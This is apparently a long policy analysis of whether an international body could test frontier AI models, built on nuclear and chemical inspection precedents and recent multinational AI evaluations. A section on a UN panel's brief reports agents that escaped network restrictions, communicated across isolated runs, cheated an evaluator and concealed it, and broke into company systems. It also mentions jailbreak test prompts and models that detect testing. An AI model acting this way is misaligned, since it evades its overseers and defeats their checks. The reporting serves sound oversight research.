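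An international AI body could use intelligence from member states in the same way. If a state reported that a developer was hiding a model with dangerous hacking skills, the body would need its own way to test the model, because otherwise it could only repeat the accusation.

The comparison is weaker for tests that use secret knowledge about weapons. In the North Korean case, the most sensitive information was how the pictures had been obtained and how good the cameras were. The building in the pictures was safe for anyone to see. When a test checks an AI model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, the correct answers are secret, so they should not be shown even in a closed meeting of 35 governments.

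### Why states hold back intelligence

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson describe a disclosure dilemma. A government faces it when it would gain by revealing what it knows about a breach of international rules, but would lose if the information spread, because others would change their behaviour in ways that hurt it. Carnegie and Carson call the gain an incrimination benefit and the loss an adaptation cost.

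During the wars in Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that alerted Serbian leaders, who went back to the mass graves and removed the evidence. The United States withheld intelligence from the war crimes tribunal for fear of similar losses. The tribunal later adopted rules to protect confidential evidence, and American disclosures then helped it indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević.

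Carnegie and Carson see two problems with trying to avoid the dilemma by publishing a conclusion without the sensitive details. The details are often what makes the information useful, and without them other governments suspect manipulation, since the accuser usually has an interest in the case. Sharing the details only with close allies does not help much either. In Carnegie and Carson's hypothetical example, the United States trusts Britain and Australia with raw intelligence on a nuclear programme but needs the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

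An international organisation with a confidentiality system, meaning rules and equipment that limit who sees sensitive material, can receive secret details, have its own experts check them, and publish only its conclusions. It needs good security and a reputation for impartiality, but it need not be leak-proof. One official said that members expected a few states to break into some of the organisation's systems, but still used those systems because most other states could not break in.

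A government can weigh the benefit of exposing a violation against the expected harm from revealing what it knows. Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit is 3 and the harm from losing its source is 10. The government will not go public, but it will tell an organisation with a one-in-five chance of leaking, because the expected harm is then 0.2 × 10 = 2. Now suppose that the information is a model's working instructions for a weapon and that the harm from a leak is 100. The expected harm rises to 20, and the government will stay silent unless the chance of a leak is below 3%. Ordinary confidentiality rules may therefore be good enough for a tip about a hidden model but not for the most dangerous test results.

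Carnegie and Carson's data suggest that almost half of international organisations have some process for handling sensitive information. In their 2019 article *The Disclosure Dilemma*, they combined new data on intelligence given to the IAEA with an analysis of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

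The second finding is harder to accept than the first because the IAEA's reforms coincided with other changes that could also have discouraged states from building secret facilities. The reforms came in the 1990s, just after the Cold War ended and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme shocked governments. The agency was also learning to detect tiny traces of nuclear material in dust, and its former staff recall that the new methods arrived "all at the same time". The number of suspected facilities could also have fallen because states had become better at hiding them.

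Confidentiality also has a political drawback. Governments still choose what to reveal, and they have little reason to expose themselves or their allies. An AI body that relied on American intelligence would probably learn a lot about Chinese models and little about American ones, and outsiders would not know what the US government had left out.

### Spying through the inspectorate in Iraq

Intelligence can also flow out of an inspectorate. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist, argues that sharing intelligence is critical to verifying arms control but creates risks for both the intelligence agencies and the inspectors (Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*). Such sharing harmed the inspectors of the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched for Iraq's banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War.

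UNSCOM uncovered Iraq's most secret weapons programme, the biological one, and traced covert deals with more than 500 companies in over 40 countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American think tank. It depended heavily on governments for experts and equipment. Ewen Buchanan, who worked there from 1995, recalled in the Yale-UN Oral History (2001) that most of the staff were on loan from governments rather than drawn from within the United Nations.

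In early 1999 the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages from Iraqi security services. On 2 March the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment they installed and ran for UNSCOM, which picked up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders. The White House declined to comment. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* explains that this mattered more than the radio interception because UNSCOM had not known about the antennas, and the information they gathered had nothing to do with its task of finding banned weapons.

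Iraq's obstruction began long before the scandal, so the scandal did not cause it. By the time the scandal broke, the inspectors had left and President Clinton had ordered a four-day bombing of Iraq in December 1998 to punish it for failing to cooperate, as FRONTLINE's *Spying on Saddam* (1999) recounts. But the reports gave Iraq a true accusation to make against the inspectors, and made it much harder to send the same organisation back.

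In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, and this time the inspectors were UN employees. The Council also took more control, and the Washington Institute judged that the new body could succeed in the field only if the political climate in the Council supported it. UNMOVIC worked at full strength for only weeks before the 2003 Iraq war, but the Carnegie Endowment found that the UN's assessments just before the war were "remarkably close" to what searchers later discovered. The American and British governments had analysts with clearances, yet they had concluded that Iraq was hiding stocks of banned weapons. In this case, being able to visit the sites helped the inspectors more than a clearance would have.

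An AI inspectorate could be used for spying, as UNSCOM was, even if its own staff were honest. If one member state lent it a secure computer for testing other countries' models, a hidden program on the machine could copy a model or record its weaknesses for that state's intelligence service. The inspectorate would need to own its equipment and let the developer's experts examine it before each test. Open-source testing software, such as the British institute's Inspect, has an advantage because anyone can read the code.

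### Iran and the information that inspections produce

After its experiences in Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA relied more on information from outside its own inspections, an approach it called "information-driven safeguards". The Carnegie Endowment (2012) reported that many member states were not kept informed while the agency's experts redesigned the system. Iran later wrote its distrust of the agency into law.

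On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board declared Iran in violation of its obligations. Israeli air strikes on Iran began the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Iran accused the agency of siding with Western countries and giving Israel a justification for the attack, according to Reuters' *Iran enacts law suspending cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog* (2025). In Iran's parliament, 221 of the 223 members present voted to suspend cooperation, according to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025). Any inspection would now need approval from Iran's Supreme National Security Council. Stimson Center's *Iran begins nuclear standoff by suspending cooperation with IAEA* describes a growing view in Tehran that the agency had turned from a "technical arbiter" into a "geopolitical instrument".

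The IAEA first replied that it was waiting for official information, and since then it has kept offering to return. In November 2026 it was "fully prepared" to resume work at short notice and encouraged Iran to consider gradual, technical steps, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. Since June 2025 they had been unable to verify a stock of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, although the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks. They did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The only inspections in the latest quarter were at the Bushehr power station, which the strikes had not damaged.

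Iran has made two complaints, and the evidence for them differs. Its foreign ministry repeated the charge of bias in November (Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026)), but that charge is hard to assess. The timing of the Board's vote is weak evidence of bias, because governments cast the votes and the inspectors do not control what Israel does with the result.

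The other complaint would carry weight even if every inspector were honest. In a statement to member states, Iran argued that it had no guarantee that inspection results would not be used for further attacks, since the United States sits on the Board and would inevitably learn them. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports this argument and the Western reply that no technical reason prevented the inspectors' return. That reply does not really answer the objection. Iran may also have something to hide and would then make the same argument, so an outsider cannot easily distinguish fear of attack from a wish to conceal.

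A country asked to open its AI laboratories could make the same objection. If inspectors established where its best model ran and how well it was defended, their findings would help a saboteur. Rules against public leaks would not solve this, because the likely attacker might sit on the governing board. The board would have to receive much less than the inspectors, perhaps only whether the country had kept its commitments. The IAEA's members have never accepted so little in a disputed case, and the North Korean case succeeded as far as it did because the Board saw the pictures.

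### Measuring a secret without revealing it

An international body can limit the information its board receives by limiting what its inspectors learn. The United States, Russia and the IAEA tried to do this from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the aim was to let the two countries place plutonium and uranium from weapons under IAEA monitoring while the material was still in a classified form.

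The IAEA normally measures nuclear material in detail. Here, the exact mass and composition of the plutonium could reveal how a warhead worked. The engineers therefore planned an instrument with an information barrier, which takes a full measurement but releases only the answer to an agreed question. It was designed to work roughly like this:

1. The owner places a closed container in the instrument. The inspectors do not see inside.
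2. A detector measures gamma rays. Each form, or isotope, of plutonium gives off rays with its own energies, so the result shows the share of each isotope.
3. A second detector counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 atoms split on their own and release several neutrons at once, and the rate of these bursts shows how much plutonium-240 is present.
4. A computer inside the barrier works out the total: mass of plutonium = mass of plutonium-240 ÷ share of plutonium-240.
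5. The computer compares the results with limits that both sides have agreed in advance, such as a minimum mass and a composition typical of weapons.
6. A light shows yes or no for each question. The detailed measurements never leave the instrument.

For example, if the container held 0.24 kilograms of plutonium-240 and this isotope made up 6% of the plutonium, the total would be 4 kilograms. If the agreed minimum were 2 kilograms, the inspectors would see a green light and learn only that the container held at least that much.

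Both sides have to trust the instrument. The owner worries that it will leak secrets, and the inspectors worry that the owner has rigged it to show green every time. The designers planned for inspectors to test it on unclassified plutonium with known properties. That would catch a crude fraud, but perhaps not a hidden switch turned on only for real weapons material. A further safeguard would be to build several copies and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

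The two sides must also fix the questions before they start. If the inspectors could keep changing the minimum mass and measuring again, each answer would halve the range of possible values, and ten answers would narrow a range of 8 kilograms to about 8 grams.

The initiative produced a model legal agreement, negotiated between 1999 and 2001, according to Rockwood, a lawyer who worked on it at the IAEA. It never led to a real inspection. Elections brought new leaders to power in Washington and Moscow, and Shea recalls that they "decided to end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". Scientists kept working on the instrument and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended. Politics rather than a technical failure stopped the project, so nobody knows how the instrument would have fared against an owner who wanted to cheat. In *Nuclear Disarmament*, Shea and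 Rockwood still think the legal agreement could serve as a basis for future ones.

In one possible information barrier for AI, a developer would load its model onto a sealed computer, a nuclear-armed state would load its secret questions and the correct answers, and the computer would report only whether the model's score was above an agreed limit. The developer would not see the questions, and the state would not see the model. International inspectors would see neither, but they would have a result they had helped to produce.

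The method would suit short questions with definite answers. It would work badly for testing agents, because an inspector who saw only a green or red light would miss cheating of the kind that the British institute found in its cyber evaluations. A second program inside the barrier could look for cheating, but the inspectors would have to trust that program too. Unlike plutonium, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

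### Managed access to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies on people more than instruments. It requires its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, to "take every precaution" to protect confidential information about civil and military sites. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection. Under a procedure called managed access, the inspected state may then cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers. It may also limit the analysis of samples to checking for chemicals listed in the convention. If it blocks the inspectors' view of something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

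The state may also ask inspectors to visit only some of the buildings, provided that the inspectors choose which ones. The chance of finding a violation then depends on how widely it is spread. Suppose that a site has 20 buildings and the inspectors may enter 5. If one building contains a violation, they have a 25% chance of picking it. If four do, the chance of picking at least one is

1 − (16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16) = 0.72

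Inspectors will therefore probably miss a cheat who can keep everything in one room, but they will probably find a large programme. The owner does not know in advance which buildings the inspectors will choose, so even a 25% chance may deter some cheats.

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are now normal business for the chemical industry. Inspectors have carried out thousands of them without putting companies out of business by revealing their secrets. There is much less evidence about challenge inspections, because no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Managed access has therefore worked where the owner was cooperating anyway, but its value against a determined cheat is unproven.

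For an AI company, managed access might let inspectors check whether a training run had stayed below an agreed size, or whether safety tests had taken place before release. Inspectors could choose a few runs at random from a complete list and examine their records, while the company hid its customers' data and its training methods. The hard part would be making sure the list was complete, because a data centre running a forbidden project looks the same as one answering customers' questions, whereas inspectors can count the buildings at a chemical plant from the road. Inspectors can also safely let a factory log off its computers, but doing so at a data centre would hide nearly everything.

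### NATO's shared clearances

NATO makes sure its people have clearances but leaves the vetting to its member states. Each state investigates its own citizens and certifies them to the alliance, and the other members accept the result. The members have agreed on common levels of secrecy and rules for storing documents. Even with a clearance, a person may see only the information needed for a particular job, and the country that supplied a secret keeps control over where it goes next.

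NATO's arrangements let people from more than thirty countries work on the same secret plans. Under a 1964 agreement, the United States gives cleared people in NATO the nuclear information they need for defence planning, but not its weapon designs. An AI body modelled on NATO would therefore probably not get the questions and answers needed for the hardest nuclear tests of AI models either.

Under this system, poor vetting by any one member can expose secrets the others have shared. Herman Simm was in charge of protecting secret information at Estonia's defence ministry, including NATO's, and passed it to Russia for years. An Estonian court convicted him of treason in 2009. NATO's members went on sharing secrets because they had a common enemy and had already decided that working together was worth some leaks.

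A body of American allies could copy this system for AI. It would need a secrecy agreement between its members, approved buildings and computer networks, and staff vetted by their own governments, a process that can take many months. It could borrow NATO's categories and many of its practices. The arrangement would not suit a body open to every state, because neither the United States nor China would accept the other's assurance that its testers were trustworthy.

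### Copyable weights, fast change and private owners

These precedents all concern physical things or places, and AI models are harder to protect in one respect. Stolen plutonium is missing from its store, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may never notice. An inspector who seals one copy learns nothing about any others. Carnegie and Carson found that states tolerate occasional leaks, but that tolerance would be reckless with the weights of a dangerous closed model, because a leak is permanent. An international body would do better to run its tests on the developer's computers than to take the model away.

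The body would then need to know that the model it tested was the one the company went on to use. This is easier to check with digital files than with plutonium, because a file can be identified by its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if any number in it changes. The company could give the inspectors the hash before the test, and they could later compare it with the hash of the model on the company's servers. Someone trustworthy would still have to calculate the second hash, and a match would not prove that the company had no other model.

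Speed is a harder problem. Nearly a year passed between North Korea's first declaration in May 1992 and the Board's finding against it, and the Trilateral Initiative spent six years on material that was hardly changing. The British institute had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. A body that negotiated each test separately would not finish its talks until after the model was released. To avoid this, an international body would need rules, equipment and secure rooms ready before anyone knew what the next model could do, and permission to change the questions without amending the treaty.

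International bodies have dealt with company secrets before. Most chemical plants belong to companies, which admit international inspectors because national laws require them to. Trade disputes can also depend on company secrets. Carnegie and Carson recount that when the European Union accused South Korea of subsidising its shipbuilders, South Korea refused to reveal the shipbuilders' costs because competitors might benefit. The Europeans could not tell whether South Korea was protecting a real secret or hiding a violation. Carnegie and Carson also report that companies' sensitive information reached the World Trade Organization more often after it improved its confidentiality rules.

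But the chemical industry is spread over many countries, so no single government can keep inspectors out of most of it. Most leading AI developers are within reach of the US government, which could refuse inspectors access to them. A treaty modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would therefore give inspectors a right to enter those companies only if the United States signed it and passed a law requiring the companies to admit them.

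## What has happened when AI assessment was done internationally?

Governments have assessed AI together since 2024, and this is more direct evidence of how an international AI body might fare than nuclear and chemical inspection. Members of the international network of national institutes have tested models jointly. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel that reports on AI to every government, and the International AI Safety Report, an older project, does something similar.

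### The network's joint tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each of the ten members did in the network's three published testing exercises. It finds no fourth in the sixteen months after the third.

| Date | Led by | Subject | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | A pilot, with some results by language | The leaders |
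| February 2025 | Singapore | Safeguards in ten languages | Singapore, with separate tests by Australia and Japan |
| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Agents: data leaks, fraud and hacking | The leaders, with tests or variations by Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office |

The report on the pilot names only the three institutes that led it. The pilot produced results in Swahili and Yoruba, but Adan and colleagues found no documented African role in analysing them.

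Much more detail is available on the second exercise, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The organisers chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and took 699 prompts from public test sets. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Another 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Members translated the English prompts into nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore's institute ran the prompts through both models, and a third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People at the members' institutes then checked the answers in languages they knew, and their verdict counted where it differed from the automatic judge's.

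On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The organisers did not disclose which model was which. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, but all were within roughly 10 to 15% of it. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models handled only about half of them safely. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other.

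The exercise also tested the automatic judge, which disagreed with the human checkers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. The judge often wrongly passed answers that began with a warning. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The model explained what the test would need and suggested seeing a lawyer. The judge passed the answer because it contained a warning, but the human checker failed it for helping. This was the most common kind of disagreement, so automatic scoring alone would probably have made the models look safer in Japanese than they were, possibly by enough to hide the whole gap with English.

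### Why the scores are hard to compare

Canada's institute tested Cantonese on 148 of the 699 prompts, and those 148 covered only privacy and intellectual property. It found the models' safety reasonably good, but the Cantonese set contained no jailbreaks, which were the hardest prompts in other languages. A hypothetical model that responds safely to half of all jailbreaks and 90% of other prompts would score 76% on the full set and 90% on a set without jailbreaks. That 14-point difference is as large as the one the exercise found between languages. Chance can also move a score of about 80% by six points either way on 148 prompts, compared with three points on the full set. Vij and colleagues allowed for this by leaving some partly translated languages out of their headline figures.

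Differences in law and custom caused a harder problem. The Canadian team translated the prompts into the Cantonese of Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt meant to test for copyright violation involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, and the Canadian copyright ran out 50 years later, so a model could help without violating copyright there. A checker in a country that protects works for 70 years after the author's death could correctly fail the same answer.

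A national institute can simply apply its own country's law. An international staff would have to choose which country's law to apply, or report a different result for each member. The problem is smallest for the dangers that governments worry about most, because whether a model has broken into a protected network, for example, doesn't depend on which country's law applies.

The exercise also had more ordinary weaknesses. Most results came from a single run, and most languages had only a few checkers, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw an answer again. Vij and colleagues acknowledge all this and present their scores as indicative. Their main aim was to find out how to run such a test, and they learned a good deal about that. For example, they recommend that testers adapt prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally.

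### Who designs the tests and who runs them

The third exercise moved on to agents. Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on hacking. The network published the results in July 2025 to coincide with its meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission. The United States did not take part. The report on the second exercise does not name it as a participant either, so the institute with the most frontier developers in its country may have joined only the pilot.

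Adan and colleagues distinguish between authority over a test's design and control of the resources needed to run it, such as computers, data and access to the models. In all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's part grew from checking Kiswahili answers in the second exercise to writing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation in the third. But Singapore or Britain ran those tasks, and there is no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise.

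Poverty does not fully explain the pattern, because Canada has no documented model runs either. Its institute translated, checked and analysed Cantonese and Farsi, much as Kenya's did with Kiswahili. Both may have preferred this role, but the documents that Adan and colleagues used cannot show whether they did. The arrangement still left the Kenyans, who were best placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, with no control over the scoring tools. In the third exercise, automatic scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

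The joint exercises are therefore weaker evidence about an international body than their long lists of participants suggest. They show that institutes can agree on a plan and divide up the languages, but not that a mixed team can run a difficult evaluation together, because one or two experienced institutes did most of the technical work on their own systems. Adan and colleagues want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work. An agency with its own staff would meet that condition for the staff, but its smaller member states could still end up supplying translations.

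The second exercise used Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which anyone can download, and its prompts are public, so it involved no unreleased models or classified material. Nothing published about the other two exercises suggests that they involved any. Such models or material would have been out of place in an exercise meant to share methods among ten governments.

Smaller groups have continued the work. In January 2026, the institutes of South Korea and Singapore finished a joint test of whether AI agents leak sensitive data while doing ordinary office tasks (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026).

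### From joint tests to shared guidance

In December 2025 the network met in San Diego, dropped the words "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and shifted its focus to the science of measurement. Britain became its coordinator. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of the British institute, argued that AI systems are used worldwide, "so our approach to evaluating them has to be global too" (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

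The US describes the same network rather differently. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the US centre aims to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter "authoritarian influence". It also says the network's consensus reflects much of the centre's own work. The US had not taken part in the last joint test, but it evidently still wanted to influence the standards.

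The network set out that consensus in February 2026, in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed on eight points. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they build it, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat it. Depending on the purpose, they should measure either the best a model can do or how it performs in ordinary use. They should check for errors, for instance by reading transcripts, and describe each test separately. They should make their headline findings clear to non-specialists, estimate how uncertain their results are, and consider different languages and cultures.

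Few evaluators would dispute any of that. Five harder questions were left open, including what evaluators should keep secret, what they should test first when money and time are short, and how they should test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it. Another was whether a test should rest on a "risk model", an account of how the thing measured could lead to real harm. The British and American institutes' work with defence agencies depends on such accounts. The last question was how flexible a report template should be. That even this was unsettled suggests that ten governments may be slow to agree on anything more sensitive.

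Members later published separate papers on some of these questions. France's institute, for example, advised evaluators to ask first which decision a test would inform and what result would change that decision, and to run light tests before more thorough ones (AISI).

In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, for outside evaluators, particularly new ones, who want to run existing tests with automatic scoring. Its practical advice covers problems that had arisen in the joint exercises. Evaluators should always score different models' answers by the same criteria, but they may need to prompt each model differently to see what it can do. They should check automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample. They should also avoid tests so easy that all the leading models do well,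 and watch for models that have seen the questions in training.

The document leaves out most of what the British institute is known for, including agents, attacks on safeguards, assessment by specialists, and studies of how much a model helps its user. It also doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results. A new international staff could use it to run a competent set of question-and-answer tests, but not to build anything like the Zero Energy range. The network plans to deal with agents next.

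### A UN panel of forty experts

The UN's project, unlike the network, has its own appointed experts. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution on 26 August 2025. The panel writes annual reports on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military field, and shorter "thematic briefs" on urgent subjects. Its work is meant to be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings.

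The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed 40 experts for the Scientific Panel on AI on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years from 12 February. They include experts from Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States (IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*). Guterres promised "rigorous, independent scientific insight" that would let all states take part on an equal footing, whatever their technological capacity (Euronews (2026)).

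Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian nominee. Its representative told the Assembly that the nominee had close links with Russian state institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank (UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). Among the panel's other supporters, Britain called trust in the panel's independence essential, while China asked the panel to treat helping countries build their own capacity as a "core issue" (Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*).

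Governments had already argued about the panel's independence when they designed it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* recounts that developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any such channel. Tony Oweke, who wrote the account, had represented the developing countries' bloc in UN negotiations on AI. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping big technology companies at a distance, but four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for American ones.

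The resolution also left the panel's rules of procedure open, because governments could not agree on more. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a plenary of all its member states that sets its rules, and governments approve its summaries for policymakers. That process makes it hard for a government to disown the results, but each cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel held its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months later.

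The panel's *Preliminary Report* covers seven fields, from the progress of AI science to child safety. It mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

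A panel that summarises existing evidence depends on whoever produced that evidence. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, criticises the report's passage on the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the post, the passage rests on two pages by Anthropic and one by Mozilla, a partner in Anthropic's programme for the model, and includes nothing after 7 April. If so, the panel relied on a company's account of its own product, although the British institute had also tested a Mythos model that month. National testing could have helped the international panel, which would not have needed any secret information to use it.

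### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

The panel's first thematic brief shows how such a body handles an emergency. Between May and July 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing AI agents in cybersecurity, some of the agents got past network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person directed the individual steps.

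*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* drew on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR, and wider research, according to the summary on its UN page. METR, a private American organisation, did the only independent investigation among these sources. The panel had no agents of its own to run and no power to demand records, so it could not have known about anything that OpenAI left out and METR did not find.

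OpenAI published its official report on 26 August (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*), and the panel released its brief 26 days later, on 21 September. That is very fast for an international scientific body, though by then OpenAI had already released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. The panel was this fast partly because it published an "advance unedited version", and its briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

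The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was. It made no recommendations, but described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might consider. It also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is an argument for collecting reports internationally.

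In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) think the panel drew the wrong lesson. They argue that the system did what it was built to do, because OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, which made harmful shortcuts the logical result. They object to wording that makes the agents sound like people, such as the statement that some "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all". They would have preferred the panel to focus on the company's legal liability.

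They are right that the wording matters, because it affects whom readers blame. But the panel did address the company's part. Its press release gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and the brief discusses civil liability and the difficulty of applying it to advanced AI. The disagreement is about how much of the behaviour came from the model and how much from the carelessly secured environment it ran in.

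More reading could not settle that question, but an experiment might, such as the simulation the British institute ran after its own testing incident in July. If the surroundings were the same for every model, GPT-6 Astra's higher rate of unsanctioned attacks must have come from the model itself. The simulation concerned a different incident and doesn't excuse anyone's poor security, but it bears directly on the dispute between the panel and its critics. The British institute could run it because it had the models and people who knew how to test them.

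### The dispute over conflicts of interest

Four days after the brief appeared, Byline Times, a British investigative newspaper, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*).

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) had already written in July, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, that the first report left unclear how the panel's independence was "understood, secured and demonstrated". They considered independence the source of the panel's value.

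A conflict of interest does not prove that anyone changed a finding, and in this case the direction of any bias is unclear. The brief was unflattering to OpenAI, so the panel does not seem to have protected the company. But Tucker and colleagues argue that alarming accounts of what a model can do also advertise it. If so, a donor with money in AI companies might not mind a frightening report. Publishing each member's interests and each donor's contribution would not settle whether the panel was biased, but it would let outsiders judge for themselves.

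National institutes have the same difficulty, since the British one recruited senior people from the companies it tests. The problem is more serious for the UN panel because its influence depends entirely on being believed. The British institute described the test behind its Zero Energy result, including the test's flaws, so even a reader who distrusted its staff could learn from the result. A panel's judgement about what a body of evidence means is harder to check.

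### Has an international staff tested an unreleased model?

Before the UN panel, the International AI Safety Report summarised the evidence for many governments. Bengio also led that report, which had an interim edition in 2024 and a full one in January 2025. The British institute hosted its secretariat, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). The report shows that experts from many countries can produce a joint assessment with a national institute's help. Like the UN panel's work, it reviews evidence and does not involve a programme of tests.

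No international staff appears to have independently tested a model before its release. That was not the job of either the network or the UN panel, so neither has tried and failed to do it.

The European Union comes closest to an exception. Its AI Office and its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, employ people from many countries, and the AI Office ran some of the tests in the network's third exercise. Adan and colleagues class the office as an institute that ran tests others had designed. ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, but it is not known to have had access to either model before release.

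A successful pre-release test by the AI Office would be only partial evidence of what a wider body could do, because the EU's legal powers make it more like a national government than like the UN. But it would show that people from many countries can work together on an unreleased model, and that a company will trust them with it.

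## Where could an intergovernmental body do better than national institutes?

No international staff appears to have tested an unreleased model, so the case for an intergovernmental body rests mostly on the drawbacks of a tester that belongs to one government. That government can change the tester's job or replace its director. It often has other business with the companies being tested, and foreigners may not believe the tester's results. The government's legal power also stops at its border. There is evidence for each of these problems, but an international body would escape some much more easily than others.

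### What one government can change

The Trump administration has renamed the American centre twice. The first change, in June 2025, also moved the emphasis away from safety, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The second followed President Trump's order of September 2026 that federal agencies use "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*).

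The centre's list of duties matters more than its name. According to NIST, the centre now evaluates "adversary" systems, guards American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, and works to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". A March presentation by NIST (2026) had already listed shaping the international environment "to support the adoption of U.S. AI" among its focus areas. Staff with these duties may still measure accurately, but a foreign government reading their results knows the staff must also help American products succeed.

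The centre has lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns lasted less than a week in April. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, sources told the Washington Post that the administration had pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which it was in dispute. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director.

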